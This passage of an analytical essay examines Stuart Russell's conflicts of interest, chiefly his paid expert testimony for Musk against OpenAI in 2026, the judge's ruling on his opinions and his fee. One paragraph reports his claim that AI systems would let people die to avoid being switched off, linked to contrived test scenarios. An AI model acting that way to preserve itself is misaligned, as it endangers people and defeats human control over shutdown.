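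Excluding people for their convictions can favor whoever has the most money. In 2005 a Scottish judge rejected a claim over a lifelong smoker's cancer, reasoning that the tobacco company's well-paid experts were less biased than unpaid ones who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy also cite a study of advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. Whenever the agency removed a member for an "intellectual" conflict, the decision favored industry, and it never removed anyone for supporting a product.

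One proposal for grant review panels would seat people with strong opinions alongside others who disagree with them, and have everyone explain their position in writing. Fewer than half the members could have financial conflicts, and those members would leave the room when the panel discussed an application that involved their interests. A government panel on AI risk that followed these rules could include both Russell and a skeptic with a Google grant, but neither could chair it.

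## Russell as a paid expert in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk hired Russell as an expert witness against OpenAI, which asked the court to bar him from testifying. In 2026 a federal judge in California found him qualified and allowed the jury to hear most of his opinions, but not his opinion that AI could cause a catastrophe. The case also brought Russell a large personal payment from someone with an interest in what he said, which he isn't known to have received through the CHAI grants.

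### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, provided most of its early money and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI responded that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor to xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

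Musk lost in May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). Because the verdict was about a deadline, it doesn't show whether the jurors thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether they believed Russell.

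Russell was Musk's only expert on the technology itself, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). His task was to explain why AI is risky and why competition tempts companies to put safety second. Musk's lawyers could then argue that a charity founded to develop AI safely had broken its commitments by pursuing profit.

### OpenAI's attempt to keep him out

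Federal judges screen expert testimony before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified witness may give an opinion if it is relevant to the case and the reasoning behind it is reliable. Lawyers call a challenge on these grounds a Daubert motion, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Neither rule requires an expert to be impartial. Each side picks and pays its own experts, and the usual remedy for bias is cross-examination in front of the jury.

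OpenAI had filed its motion by late February, when Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) reported that both sides were trying to exclude evidence. OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They also called his views dystopian, speculative and alarmist. Marc Andreessen has similarly complained about people who are "paid to be doomers", but the passages The Decoder quotes concern Russell's lectures and opinions, not his center's funding.

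The best-known reply came from the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors OpenAI. It pointed out that Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell, and that in 2015 Altman had said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The group has its own dispute with OpenAI, which had served it with a sweeping subpoena in the same lawsuit. But its facts are easy to check, and they make it hard for OpenAI to call the fear of extinction a fringe view. They don't show that Russell had a reliable basis for his opinions, which OpenAI also disputed, because he and Altman could both have signed the statement without good evidence for it.

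At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Russell's opinions lacked adequate scientific support and were simply his personal views, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. They didn't dispute his academic credentials. When the judge said she would probably let him testify, they asked her at least to bar his view that AI could threaten humanity's existence, saying it might make jurors worry about themselves and their families.

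### The ruling, opinion by opinion

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 25 March 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2*. Russell had summarized his evidence as four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the case | Admitted |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks | Irrelevant to the case | Admitted |
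| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Based on his say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody addresses them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

She first found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, mostly before CHAI existed, and had published extensively in the field, including on AI safety.

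OpenAI objected that Russell had offered no opinion on its own safety practices. The judge thought his general opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She didn't find the first two opinions unfairly prejudicial, because Musk himself had started a for-profit AI company. Presumably she meant that warnings about AI companies would reflect on both sides.

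For the third opinion, she relied on Russell's experience, including his policy work and co-founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited an earlier case in which forty years in an industry gave a witness enough basis to testify, and noted that Russell had also pointed to the huge private investment in AI. A critic might see the same association as evidence of bias, since FLI has given it $3.8 million. Leading it has probably taught Russell how governments and companies behave, and also given him a cause to defend.

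Gonzalez Rogers rejected Russell's fourth opinion because it relied on other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI had objected that he hadn't analyzed the estimates himself, and Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert can draw on other people's work but can't simply pass on their statements to the jury, because the people who made them can't be cross-examined. Gonzalez Rogers also found that, so far as the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

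The judge wouldn't let jurors take Russell's word on how likely a catastrophe is, a question on which most people have to rely on experts. She didn't rule that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that Russell was wrong to fear one.

### The numbers he would not adopt

Russell had already supported OpenAI's point in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on 2 December 2025. A lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. Russell called this the right question, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from, and he thought the 25% he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu was just Acemoglu's best guess. He said a percentage was hard to give partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

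He instead proposed a limit of about one in 100 million a year, similar to the one in his interview that month, and said that nothing he had heard from executives or other experts suggested that AI was anywhere near that safe. The argument needs only a rough estimate of the real risk. A risk of 1% a year would be a million times the limit, and if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the real risk would still be a thousand times the limit. But Russell was relying on estimates from people whose reasoning he couldn't explain.

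At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had determined a risk of 1% to 3% a year over ten years, whereas Musk's lawyers said that he had only cited industry leaders to show that a risk existed. Both accounts could have come from the same document. Over ten years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a 3% yearly risk to about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰), close to the 10% and 25% attributed to the chief executives of Google and Anthropic in his December interview. OpenAI's range may therefore be the executives' estimates converted to yearly rates over a decade. If the range was Russell's own, it was 10 to 30 times the risk implied by his remarks in that interview.

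His candor in the deposition counts in his favor, since a witness who only wanted to please the side paying him had a reason to defend a number. He was less careful when he said in the same deposition that AI systems "consider their own existence to be more important than that of human beings" and would let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer suggests he may have been thinking of Anthropic's experiments, in which models faced that choice in an invented scenario. If so, he presented what some models did in a contrived test as a settled trait of AI systems in general.

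### What the jury heard

Musk's lawyers expected to call Russell on 30 April, but first the two sides argued over one of his slides, which mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, said the judge had barred only numerical estimates of that risk. Her written reasons gave this some support, since they were mostly about the probabilities. But she had excluded Russell's whole opinion on the risk, and she told Molo that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, according to Piedmont Exedra.

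Molo said the risk was real. "I believe that you believe that," the judge replied, adding that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that she told the lawyers this was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, though a federal court might one day hold one. So her reasons for limiting Russell's testimony went beyond the quality of his evidence. She didn't want the lawyers to turn a dispute about a charity into a trial of the technology, and she doubted that Musk was the right person to bring such a case.

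Russell testified on Monday 4 May. He listed dangers including racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments that drive some chatbot users into psychosis. He also warned that AI could help people with evil intent. Critics of AI safety often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms like these. The judge's ruling had left Russell little else to discuss, so the list doesn't show how he ranks these harms against extinction.

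Russell spent much of his testimony on his third opinion, which was about competition and was probably the most useful one to Musk. He said AGI would be so valuable that the first few companies to build it could come to control most of the world's economic activity, and safety might become a secondary consideration. Each company felt it had to be in the race, although making AI safe was still an unsolved scientific problem, according to Local News Matters.

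OpenAI's lawyers objected that parts of Russell's testimony were speculative or outside the scope of the case, and the judge sustained several objections. They also asked her to strike his mention of Mythos, an Anthropic model. These details come from AI Law Wiki's *News-May-04-2026* (2026), which summarizes The Verge's coverage and is a weak source on its own.

During Russell's cross-examination, a lawyer suggested that Tesla, one of Musk's companies, was trying to develop AGI, and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he didn't know whether Tesla was doing that, but that if it was, "then, yes". The answer didn't help Musk, who had hired him, but it is only slight evidence of independence. Russell had just told the jury that every company felt this pressure, so he could hardly have made an exception for Musk.

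The published accounts of the cross-examination don't mention money from Open Philanthropy or FLI.

Russell's testimony may not have helped Musk much. He was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies or go through its corporate documents in detail, and eWeek concluded that the cross-examination had narrowed the legal relevance of what he said. The Verge's reporter didn't understand how his testimony bore on the dispute. Russell gave the jury no opinion on whether OpenAI was less safe than its rivals, which weakened Musk's case but also limits what a critic can make of the fee.

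### The fee

News reports disagree on Russell's rate. The Associated Press reported $5,000 an hour, in a story republished as SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The Verge reported $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that, according to AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which reposted The Verge's live coverage. According to The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour*, the $5,000 rate covers up to 40 hours of preparation, which would fit a two-step fee like The Verge's with a higher starting rate.

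Federal rules require a hired expert to state his pay in the report he gives the other side, but the judge didn't mention Russell's figure in her order, and no other court record of it appears to be public.

The total matters more than the rate. Russell disclosed that he had earned roughly $250,000 from the case, about 20% of his annual earnings (Frances Wang, KGO, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). That would pay for 50 hours at a flat $5,000 an hour, or 100 hours at the rates The Verge reported. The disclosed figures imply that he earns around $1.25 million a year, far more than Berkeley normally pays a professor, so most of his income probably comes from outside the university.

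The Musk fee was probably larger than any summer pay Russell may have drawn from CHAI's grants in a single year. Summer pay can add at most a third to a nine-month salary, so one summer could match the fee only if his university salary were at least $750,000. Several summers together might add up to more.

### A stronger conflict of interest than the grants

By the standards of the Institute of Medicine committee, the fee was a serious conflict of interest. It was personal income, made up a large share of what Russell earned in a year, and came from Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Musk had also paid for FLI's first research grants, one of which went to Russell, though that sum was small and passed through a nonprofit. Russell profited personally from giving his view on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so he wasn't disinterested on that question even in the narrowest sense.

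Some features of the arrangement reduce the risk to Russell's independence. He was paid by the hour, so his fee didn't depend on who won. The work was temporary, whereas CHAI has relied on its main funder for most of a decade. He disclosed the payment under oath, and the opposing side could question him about it. Both sides hired experts, as parties to large American lawsuits almost always do.

Russell had also published his general views before Musk's lawyers hired him, so the fee can't have given him those opinions. The lawyers no doubt chose him because he held them, and Open Philanthropy's staff had chosen him for the same reason ten years earlier. But the fee might have affected his emphasis, such as how readily he presented an industry-wide problem in a trial where only one AI developer was accused.

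OpenAI's failure to exclude Russell is good evidence of his competence, since its expensive lawyers had a strong motive to keep him out and didn't contest his credentials. But the ruling doesn't establish that he is impartial, or even right. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers explained that the question about Musk's damages expert was whether his method was unreliable, not whether the court agreed with him. She treated financial interest as something for jurors to weigh, and allowed evidence about xAI partly because Musk's own incentives were at issue.

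Gerrit De Vynck of the *Washington Post* said after the verdict that the trial had brought a lot of transparency to OpenAI (Bennett and Holmes, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial also produced a figure for Russell's outside income, which a decade of grant pages had not. Russell has since continued to comment on OpenAI, and readers of those comments have more reason to want to know about the Musk fee than about the CHAI grants.
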